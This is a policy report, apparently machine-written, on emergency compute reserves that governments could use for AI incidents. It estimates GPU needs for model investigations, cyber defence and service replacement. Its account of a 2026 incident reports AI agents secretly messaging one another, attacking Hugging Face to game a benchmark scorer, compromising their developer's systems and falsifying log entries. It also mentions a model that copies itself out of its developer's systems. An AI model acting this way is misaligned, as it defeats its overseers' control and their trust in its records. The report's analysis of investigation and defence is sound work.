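# Emergency compute reserves and surge cloud contracts for government response to AI incidents

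## What it means to hold computing in reserve

An emergency compute reserve is any arrangement, made in advance, that gives a government extra computing power in a crisis. The machines may belong to the government, to universities and national laboratories, or to a cloud company that has promised to supply them on demand. Most existing schemes were designed for pandemics, natural disasters or war. Emergencies involving artificial intelligence are a newer concern, and they raise the question of whether governments should secure computing power before one happens, and in what form.

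The argument for settling this early is that a government may not have time to do so during an incident. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of AI crisis scenarios and assesses whether a competent government could field a given capability quickly enough without specific preparation. Of the 13 capabilities rated, 12 mostly needed preparation. The gap was widest in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system and narrowest for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could absorb some of the work. This is thin evidence, because only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the full list were rated and the research team assigned the ratings itself. The capabilities are also broad functions, such as cutting off a model already in use, so the result bears on computing power only indirectly. A more relevant but tentative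 finding is that capabilities that depend on private AI infrastructure looked harder to improvise. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) puts the private share of American compute at almost 94 percent.

### The machines and what runs on them

Compute means computing capacity, here mostly data-centre machines fitted with AI chips. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chip that was first used for computer graphics and now does the parallel processing that AI requires. Planners count capacity in GPUs and in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Both numbers matter because the same total of GPU-hours can take very different lengths of time to deliver. A hundred GPUs deliver 2,400 GPU-hours in a day, while a single GPU takes a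 hundred days, which is too slow for an emergency.

Many users rent computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, which owns the data centres and lets customers use its machines over a network, often billing by the hour. Renting suits intermittent work, provided the company has spare machines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, describes an industry struggling to meet demand for the best chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had suffered outages and at times rationed its service at peak hours. A government that waits for a crisis before renting has to compete with other customers for scarce machines.

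Training is the long process in which a model learns from data, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. Engineers measure input and output text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while other developers keep them and sell access to the model. A government with spare GPUs can therefore run an open-weight model on its own initiative, but it can run a closed model only if the developer cooperates or the law compels it to.

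Classified work has to run in an accredited facility, meaning a data centre that the government has approved for classified information, and money cannot quickly remove this constraint. In the United States these sites are physically separate from ordinary ones, follow stricter security rules and use networks that are not connected to the public internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, companies cannot convert a commercial data centre to classified use at short notice. By May 2026 the classified sites had fallen behind. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and the shortage hampered the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing or using those versions. The White House approved a $9 billion request to catch up, subject to approval by Congress, and redirected $800 million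 for faster purchases. Even with the money, the agencies faced a significant delay before the data centres could be built. They could have moved some problems to unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets.

An AI incident could easily produce this kind of work, because the evidence might include intelligence about a foreign attacker or a list of unpatched security flaws in government networks.

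### AI incidents and the three jobs they create

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. These definitions are meant for reporting, where breadth is useful, but they also cover incidents that don't require large amounts of computing to address, such as a hiring program that breaks labour law.

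Egan and colleagues define AI incidents for a coordinated federal response. Their definition covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger critical infrastructure or national security. This is closer to what a compute reserve needs, but it needs two additions. First, it should include hazards, which may justify emergency work before any harm occurs, because investigators who suspect a model is dangerous should not have to wait for proof. Second, it should include the loss of an AI service on which a government depends. Such a service may disappear without any malfunction because its owner goes out of business, withdraws it as unsafe or falls out with the customer. For a compute reserve, an AI incident is therefore any actual or threatened attack, failure, misuse or loss of an AI system that is serious enough to need a government response.

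Such an incident can create three jobs for the reserve. The first is investigating a model by running it, or a copy, repeatedly under controlled conditions to find out what it does and what triggers that behaviour. The second is cyber defence, which means using AI models to search software for weaknesses, prepare repairs and look for intruders, preferably faster than the attackers work. The third is replacing a withdrawn service by hosting a substitute model for the people and systems that relied on the old one.

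The jobs place different demands on a reserve. An investigation can proceed in bursts but may need the tightest security. Cyber defence can use almost any number of machines, because there is always more software to search. A replacement service has to carry its users' daily traffic from the first day until a permanent arrangement is ready.

The US government has already faced something close to the case where a reserve would have to replace a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain threat after a dispute over terms of use. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House chief of staff still authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, to get around the chip shortage. The government had too few modern chips in the right buildings, so it found it hard to stop using a supplier that the Pentagon had blacklisted.

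### Four ways to obtain the capacity

A government that owns its reserve buys machines, uses them for ordinary work and switches them to emergency work in a crisis. The formal decision to switch is called activation. It normally leads to preemption, which means stopping or delaying ordinary jobs so that urgent ones can run. In May 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for something close to an owned reserve, a dedicated supply under government control that Lehane (2026) called "strategic compute". The word "reserve" is also used for computing that is not held for emergencies. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes CalCompute, a scheme in a California bill, as a public AI compute reserve, but the paper is about access to compute for organisations that create public goods. Such machines become an emergency reserve only when somebody has the authority to interrupt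 their users.

A pooled reserve consists of machines that public, academic and private owners lend for emergency work under a common procedure. US science officials proposed one in 2021, the National Strategic Computing Reserve.

Under a standby contract, a provider agrees before any crisis to supply a stated amount of capacity when the government requests it. The government usually pays a retainer, a fee for readiness that it owes even if it never requests the capacity.

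Under legal priority, the government issues a priority-rated order, which a supplier must by law fill before its other orders. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 provides this power. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed using Title I of the act to move contracts for gas turbines and transformers up the queue, so that AI data centres get power sooner. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) considered the act as a way for government to acquire GPUs for a public cloud. Both proposals concern building things over months or years. In an AI emergency, the government would want machines that are already running another customer's work, and these are harder to demand.

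A government should probably expect to combine these methods. Only buying machines, or paying someone else to add them, increases the total supply, while a pool or a priority-rated order changes who can use existing machines.

### Compute compared with oil and masks

Advocates of a computing reserve draw analogies to physical stockpiles. Lehane compares strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's store of crude oil, while acknowledging differences. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies inspired its pilot office for a computing reserve.

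IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* makes a serious argument for comparing compute to oil, on the grounds that both are scarce, concentrated, controllable and of great economic and military use. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent. Nvidia has between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. These figures give governments, especially those outside the United States, good reason to worry about being cut off. They show that compute is worth securing, but the comparison with oil starts to fail on whether compute can be stored.

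Computing time can't be stored like oil. If a GPU sits idle for an hour, that hour is lost, and the owner has still paid for the chip, the building and some of the power. A sensible reserve therefore keeps its machines busy and relies on preemption, which means interrupting other work in an emergency. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that when laboratories and companies lent computers to Covid-19 research, the diversion delayed other scientific projects and put a heavy load on staff. Its preferred comparisons are the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the Merchant Marine, civilian aircraft and ships that the military can call on in a crisis. These are better models than a stockpile because the aircraft and ships do commercial work between crises.

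Chips also lose value quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that AI hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the equivalent of a $100 million cluster would cost about $34 million three years later. The estimate predates the shortage of 2026, and scarcity may well keep the price of older chips higher. IAPS notes that a flagship Nvidia GPU cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier, after inflation, though the newer chip is also far more powerful.

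Price is only part of ageing. Nvidia releases a new chip almost every year, and developers build their largest models around the latest ones. Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April 2026, could run on the previous generation, though less efficiently; the newest ChatGPT models could not. Old chips can still become more useful for tasks that don't need the newest models. The same Stanford report found that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Hardware getting 30 percent cheaper each year explains only about a factor of two, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller models and better software, and some of those improvements also work on old chips. An ageing reserve therefore gets better at any fixed task even as it becomes less able to run the newest models, and which of these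 matters more depends on the job.

Masks expire too, but a nurse can use one straight from the box, while computers need more support. The National Science and Technology Council concluded from the pandemic that responders needed expertise, software, data and agreements as well as advanced machines. Staff may be the most expensive item. Egan and colleagues drew up a budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, that put $34.2 million a year into a hundred employees and $5 million into compute. That budget is for routine evaluation, and a replacement service would spend more on compute than on staff. Even so, a government that bought GPUs and hired nobody could do very little with them.

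Data and permission will probably be harder to get in an AI incident than in a pandemic. Virologists mostly wanted to share their results, whereas the weights and usage logs of a suspect model belong to a company that may be facing lawsuits. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency legal authority to obtain what it needs to find the cause of an incident, including extensive black-box access, which lets investigators query a model without seeing its weights. Many governments have no such authority. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the UK government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. Ordinary contracts can also be an obstacle. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the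 NSA, so in May 2026 new chips alone would not have let the agency switch to OpenAI's models.

### Four tests for any arrangement

Four questions apply to every way of obtaining capacity, for each of the three jobs.

Reserve capacity is available only if it exists, the government has a claim on it that holds when other customers want the same machines, and it survives the incident. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker, warned US officials during their consultation on a computing reserve that an emergency might disrupt the reserve's own machines. The danger is acute in AI incidents because Egan and colleagues expect compute providers to be among the first to detect and respond to them. A cloud company might be fighting off an attack when the government asks it for capacity to respond to the same attack.

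A compute reserve has to be available quickly enough for the incident at hand. Activation time is measured from the decision to activate until useful work begins, and it includes signing agreements, clearing other jobs, moving data and loading the model. An arrangement that takes three weeks to activate could support a long investigation but be useless against an attack that spreads in hours.

Whether reserved computing is technically suitable depends on much more than the number of GPUs. The chips need enough memory for the model in question, and the largest models also need fast connections between machines. The software has to work on the chips, and the building has to supply the power and cooling.

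How secure the reserve must be depends on the job. A substitute for an office writing assistant may be able to run in an ordinary commercial cloud, but anything involving classified evidence needs an accredited facility. A model under investigation needs strong isolation whether or not the evidence is secret. Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud machines. Investigators who examined such a model on a rented cluster with an open internet connection would give it another chance to escape.

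## Computing needed to investigate a misbehaving model

An investigation into a misbehaving model tries to find out what the model did, why, and whether it would do it again. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines one kind of event that calls for such an investigation. In a "control incident", AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by using software tools, sometimes for days with little supervision, and "super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. Investigators may not know at first which kind of case they have, so they need enough computing to test both explanations.

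### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best public record of what such an investigation requires comes from an incident in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI investigated and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved: two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their account in *Brief independent investigation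 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, in three visits between late July and mid-August, mainly because the data arrived in stages. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. A full copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. During the second visit they realized that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at about 30 percent. On the third visit they had around 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. They substantially rewrote the report after each return visit.

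Nobody could have read this material in the time available, because a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. The investigators instead used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. OpenAI raised their rate limit and gave them the model time for free, which they valued at about $400,000.

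Wijk and colleagues report that they could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and cut off even its own researchers' access. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not fetch it themselves. Their seven agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that.

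The investigators also could not fully trust GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the logs, because about 5 percent of the agents in the incident had run on it. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as the team could tell, the agents did this only in small trials.

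### From the weights to a tested fix

A fuller investigation would have had six steps: obtaining the weights and logs, hosting the model in isolation, reading the logs, rerunning the behaviour, examining the model's internal workings and testing a fix. The METR team did only part of this, but its figures allow an estimate of the computing needed for the rest, here for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights).

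**Obtaining the weights and logs** takes very little computing. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte, which a ten-gigabit network link can transfer in about 13 minutes. The 1,300 transcripts would take up 26 gigabytes if they averaged 5 million tokens, at about four bytes per token. The hard parts are getting permission and knowing what to ask for. Investigators don't need permission to obtain the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that the US government's testing centre assessed in 2026, but the developer of a closed model may refuse to help unless the law compels it to.

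Logs are also useful only if the developer kept them in good order. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that developers collect and retain evidence, but it is voluntary, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection as an area for future work. Even OpenAI's records lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times within its time and computing constraints, so the investigators estimated them.

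**Hosting the model** depends on memory. If each server has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, the weights alone need six GPUs, and a full server leaves about 500 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. If the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, one copy needs two servers. To find when in training a behaviour first appeared, an investigator will also want to run earlier saved versions of the model, and each version running at the same time needs its own server.

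Isolation mostly requires additional ordinary computers to stand in for the websites, tools and other systems that the agents used. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave. They also advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. That advice is for routine testing, and it applies even more to a model that has already broken out once.

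**Reading the logs** takes more computing when the logs are longer, the investigators make more sweeps or the reading model is larger. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Twelve sweeps over 6.5 billion tokens come to 78 billion tokens. If the reading model is as large as the misbehaving one and each GPU manages a quadrillion operations a second in practice, the job takes about 43,000 GPU-hours, or 300 GPUs for six days. This assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are sparse and use only a fraction of them. A model that used a tenth of its parameters would need 30 GPUs for the same six days.

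METR's $400,000 bill provides a rough check. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that would rent 100,000 GPU-hours, though the true figure was probably lower because developers charge for more than the chips. The average transcript length is a guess and could easily be too low. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single evaluation of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens. If the average transcript were that long, the estimate would be 2.6 times as high.

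A larger uncertainty is how many logs investigators have to read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it found the relevant ones with a simple text search for the message board's address. Without such a marker, the investigators might have had to read every transcript. Reading 20,000 transcripts would be about fifteen times as much work, and a dense model would need several thousand GPUs to read them in the same six days.

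**Rerunning the behaviour** is the natural way to test an explanation, but it takes the most computing of any step in this example, and METR's team could not do it. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. An investigator with access to the model could remove the impossible tasks, run the agents again and see whether they still cheated. Because a model does not act the same way every time, each condition needs several runs.

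In this incident the agents worked as a group, so one repeat means running about 1,200 of them together. At 5 million tokens per agent, that is 6 billion tokens. If one server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its agents, a repeat takes about 6,700 GPU-hours, and five conditions with four repeats each take 133,000. This estimate is somewhat high because part of every transcript is tool output, which the model only had to read, and models read text faster than they write it.

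More GPUs let investigators run more repeats at once, but they do not make each repeat much faster. Nearly three days passed between the first message on the board and the break-in. Investigators can save time by restarting the agents from shortly before the behaviour began, if someone saved the state of the surrounding systems as well.

**Examining activations** means recording the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. Researchers search these numbers for patterns that accompany behaviour the model's text may not reveal, such as deception. Processing a billion tokens takes only about 560 GPU-hours, but the activations take up a lot of storage. If each layer produces 16,384 values per token, at two bytes per value, one layer's activations for a billion tokens take about 33 terabytes, and those of a hundred layers take 3.3 petabytes. Investigators would therefore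 store activations from only a few layers, or analyse them as they are produced and then delete them. For both methods, investigators need the model's weights and must be able to modify the software that runs it, which they cannot do through ordinary customer access.

**Testing a fix** repeats much of the earlier work. A fix that changes only the surrounding systems needs only more reruns. If the fix involves retraining the model, memory becomes the constraint again. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion parameters take 16 terabytes, or at least 84 GPUs. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than hosting the model. The reruns should include conditions that nobody used in designing the fix, since the model may have learned to behave only in the cases it was trained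 on.

The table adds up the steps that use the most chip time. Its figures for the sparse model are based on an assumed output of 10,000 tokens a second per server.

| Step | Work assumed | GPU-hours, dense model | GPU-hours, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the logs | 12 sweeps of 6.5 billion tokens | 43,000 | 4,300 |
| Rerunning the behaviour | 20 repeats with 1,200 agents | 133,000 | 27,000 |
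| Recording activations | 1 billion tokens | 560 | 56 |
| Testing a fix | 10 further repeats | 67,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | | 244,000 | 44,000 |

With 512 GPUs, the whole programme would take about 20 days for the dense model and four for the sparse one, but waiting time in the reruns would extend the four days to a week or more. With 128 GPUs, it would take eleven weeks for the dense model and two for the sparse one. These are estimates for one unusually large incident. Investigating a single agent that misbehaved in one conversation might require one server for an afternoon.

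### What the evaluation institutes have

In the United States, the job would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The centre has recently changed its name, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. Those arrangements are poorly suited to an emergency in which the developer may be reluctant to cooperate and the evidence may be secret. The description gives no figure for the centre's computing.

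Budgets give only a rough idea of scale, because an institute can also borrow machines from other public bodies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025. If it had spent all of that on GPUs at $4 an hour, it could have kept about 285 running all year. The $5 million that Egan and colleagues budgeted for compute would pay for half as many. CAISI's British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, started with £100 million (about $125 million).

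The British institute has also released Transect, a free tool for reading logs. It turns a long agent transcript into a timeline and lets a reviewer trace each label a model has assigned back to the passage behind it. The tool is meant to address two problems that METR's team ran into. According to AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026), reconstructing events from a long transcript can take significant time and specialist knowledge, and the models that help with the reading can be wrong.

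The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published a plan to expand CAISI into a larger body called CAISI+. It would evaluate dangerous models, conduct research and give the President and the National Security Council emergency assessments. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

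The plan uses little computing by industry standards. The memo cites other researchers' estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating advanced AI would need 128 to 512 of the best GPUs. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 GPUs. The estimate only partly applies to an emergency, since it was made for a different purpose, but the worked example suggests that the upper end is about right for a large investigation and the lower end would be too slow for a dense model.

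Security makes the cluster expensive to prepare. CAISI+ would do its most sensitive work in a building with no connection to outside networks, protected to Security Level 5, which RAND, a research institute, defined as the level needed to keep model weights safe from the most capable states. Less sensitive evaluations would run at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The memo also suggests discussing surge capacity for AI crises with the federal pilot programme for a computing reserve. In the first six months, CAISI+ would borrow classified computing from the laboratories. Construction of the secure site would begin only after 12 to 18 months, so a government that approved the plan during an incident would get very little from it.

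### The developer's cluster or a government one

A government could send investigators to the developer, as METR's team went to OpenAI, or run the model on its own machines. Practical considerations mostly favour the developer's site, because the model already runs there on suitable chips, with software the company's engineers wrote for it. A government cluster bought two years earlier may have the wrong chips, as the intelligence agencies found with the newest ChatGPT models. Even with the right chips, someone has to get the developer's software working, probably with help from the company's engineers.

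To reproduce the behaviour, investigators would also have needed a copy of the shared internal store of software packages through which the OpenAI agents made contact. A copy of the model on a clean government server would have lacked that channel. Wijk and colleagues also learned a good deal from OpenAI staff. They spoke with nine of the company's researchers in some depth, partly to understand how it had put the datasets together.

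Theft is a risk at both sites. The Federation of American Scientists cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's view that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories are secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a valuable model. Moving the weights creates a second copy to protect, and a government building holding suspect models from several companies would be an obvious target. According to the memo, CAISI+ could not host model weights without unacceptable risk unless it had a sufficiently secure cluster. For a government without such a cluster, the developer's site is the less risky choice.

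The best reason for investigators to stop using the developer's computing is independence. In the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, chose the early transcripts, supplied the computing and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter praised the investigators but argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted the law to require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

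A government could move only the logs, however, which are much easier to take away than a working model. They don't need a particular chip, they would fit on a memory stick, and stealing them would not give a thief the model. They would still need a secure building because they contain trade secrets, which is why OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts of its agents' reasoning in the published report. Working on government machines would also let investigators choose a different model to read the logs. Another LessWrong commenter asked why the team had not used an open-weight model, whose internal workings researchers could examine for signs of bias towards the agents. A government could do this on a few dozen GPUs and would need only the logs from the developer. The reruns and the work on activations could stay at the developer's site under government supervision, at least until a suitable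 building exists.

### Whether chips are the bottleneck

A reasonable objection is that none of this calls for a compute reserve, because investigators lack access and expertise. METR's experience largely supports this. More GPUs would not have let the team query a model that OpenAI had made inaccessible, or broadened the seven questions. The team's evidence improved most when OpenAI provided a better set of transcripts. The team also had more machine output than it could use. Its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators had no time to read and use much of the final results. Three more people would probably have helped more than another $400,000 of computing.

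At $4 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs for the dense version of the worked example would cost about $1 million, a small sum for a government facing a serious incident. A modest standby contract would cover the work if it can run in a commercial cloud and the cloud has spare machines.

But METR's investigation used little computing partly because it had little access. It ran no experiments on the main model, and experiments account for more than four-fifths of the GPU-hours in the worked example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. That would require reruns on several saved versions of the model. A government that gained the legal right to investigate these questions would need several hundred suitable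 GPUs soon afterwards. Even the small team at OpenAI found the higher usage limits very helpful.

The objection is weakest for secure machines. Within months, a government can negotiate access or hire people to read logs, and it can rent ordinary GPUs even faster if the market allows, but it cannot quickly obtain a building secure enough to hold a dangerous model's weights. For investigations, the part of a reserve that most needs an early start is therefore a few hundred GPUs in a very secure place, with staff who have already practised loading someone else's model onto them.

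## Computing needed for cyber defence and for replacing a withdrawn service

A few hundred GPUs can support even a large investigation. Cyber defence can need thousands because there is so much software to check. Replacing a lost AI service can also need thousands, because the replacement has to run every day until something permanent takes over.

### How models find, confirm and patch flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Some of the worst allow remote code execution, which means the attacker can run a program on somebody else's computer over a network. To find such a flaw, an AI model reads the source code and traces how the program uses outside data, looking for places where it handles that data unsafely. The work is almost all inference, so the computing needed depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

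To confirm that the flaw is real, the model then writes a short piece of code that should trigger it and runs that code against an isolated copy of the software. This often takes many attempts and uses ordinary processors as well as GPUs. Next, the model drafts a patch, reruns the software's tests and repeats the attack to see whether it now fails. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then decide whether to accept the patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

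Finding software flaws can now be very cheap. Kues (2026), in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, reports using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a remote code execution flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, for about $25 of model use. This was a single success, though, and we can't infer much from it about how much money is spent on searches that find nothing.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes patching as the new bottleneck, because defenders already have more reports than they can handle. It gives no price for confirming or patching a flaw, but it reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks counted more than 500,000 as fixed.

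These figures allow a rough estimate of the computing a government would need to check 10,000 codebases in a week during an emergency. Searching each codebase once, at $25 per search, would cost $250,000, enough to rent about 370 GPUs for the week at $4 per GPU-hour. However, a single search would miss many flaws. Searching each codebase 20 times and spending as much again on confirming and patching flaws would cost $10 million, enough to rent about 15,000 GPUs for a week or 1,500 for ten weeks. The actual number of GPUs needed would be lower, because developers' prices cover more than chips.

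Engineers to review the fixes may be harder to find than GPUs. Codex Security's automatic count implies about 17 fixes per codebase, or 170,000 for the whole emergency. If an engineer needed half an hour to check each one, the government would need more than 2,100 engineers for a week. A hundred engineers could keep up with the output of only about 700 GPUs. Many of the fixes are presumably minor and could wait, but someone would still have to identify those.

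### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that allowed remote code execution. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the flaws to a security audit in 2024. The PHP team took no action at the time. It could not agree on a fix, nobody knew how to turn the flaw into remote code execution, and work stalled and restarted for months.

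On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws to PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, and another security firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that it took two weeks to get from the old bug to working exploits.

The defenders had good access to models and some money. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects, gave PHP access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (June 2026) describes how a new security team used a grant to arrange models and budgets for scanning.

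PHP's developers needed all of the roughly ten weeks between Calif's report and the release on 21 October. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Secrecy failed in the last two days, when rumours spread on social media, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and a firm called Chainguard released software containing the fix before PHP did. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

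Computing was probably not the constraint. Greig reports that the PHP Foundation blamed the earlier delay on serious drawbacks in every available fix. One might break existing websites, another might let attackers crash servers, and a third might need changes to so many third-party extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. Only a few core developers understood the affected code well enough to choose, and they had other duties. They made the fix their top priority on 11 August, and it still took until October. More computing might have shortened the debate by letting them test each candidate fix against thousands of extensions at once, but they would still have had to choose one.

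Spare computing would have been more useful after the release. PHP issued patches only for version 8.2 and later. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. A government could use models to find old installations on its networks, adapt the fix to abandoned versions and test the result on each agency's websites. It could divide this work among many machines. Because the flaw would already be public, most of the work could run in an ordinary commercial cloud. The work would also be urgent, since attackers can study a published patch to learn how the flaw works.

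A government could help before the release only if somebody told it about the flaw. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP case. Under that plan, the maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. A government that wants to use its reserve early therefore needs good relations with a lot of maintainers, many of them volunteers.

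### Access programmes for defenders

Developers run the strongest cyber models on their own machines and choose who may use them. Most defenders therefore get the computing along with access to the model, and a government cannot get either by buying GPUs.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that otherwise block some legitimate security work, and OpenAI recommends it to most defenders. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for finding new flaws and writing exploits to test them. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal assurances that their work is authorised. Since September, individual users have also needed hardware security keys.

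The tier matters a great deal for some tasks but much less for ordinary defence. When OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2 percent. In another OpenAI test, on finding flaws and writing good reports about them, the general model did better than the specialist.

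By June 2026 OpenAI had access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and some EU institutions, and it was working with US agencies. It also lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare build its models into their services, so their customers benefit without using the models directly. Anthropic's counterpart, Project Glasswing, gives 50 partners access to its Mythos model. The partners found more than 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*.

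These programmes settle who may use a model, which is the slower part to arrange in a crisis. An agency that has not enrolled beforehand will spend the first days of an attack proving its identity. But OpenAI doesn't promise any government a set amount of capacity in its Daybreak announcements, and in an attack that threatens everyone, all approved defenders would compete for the same machines. A government that relies on such a programme should negotiate guaranteed capacity as well as permission to use the model.

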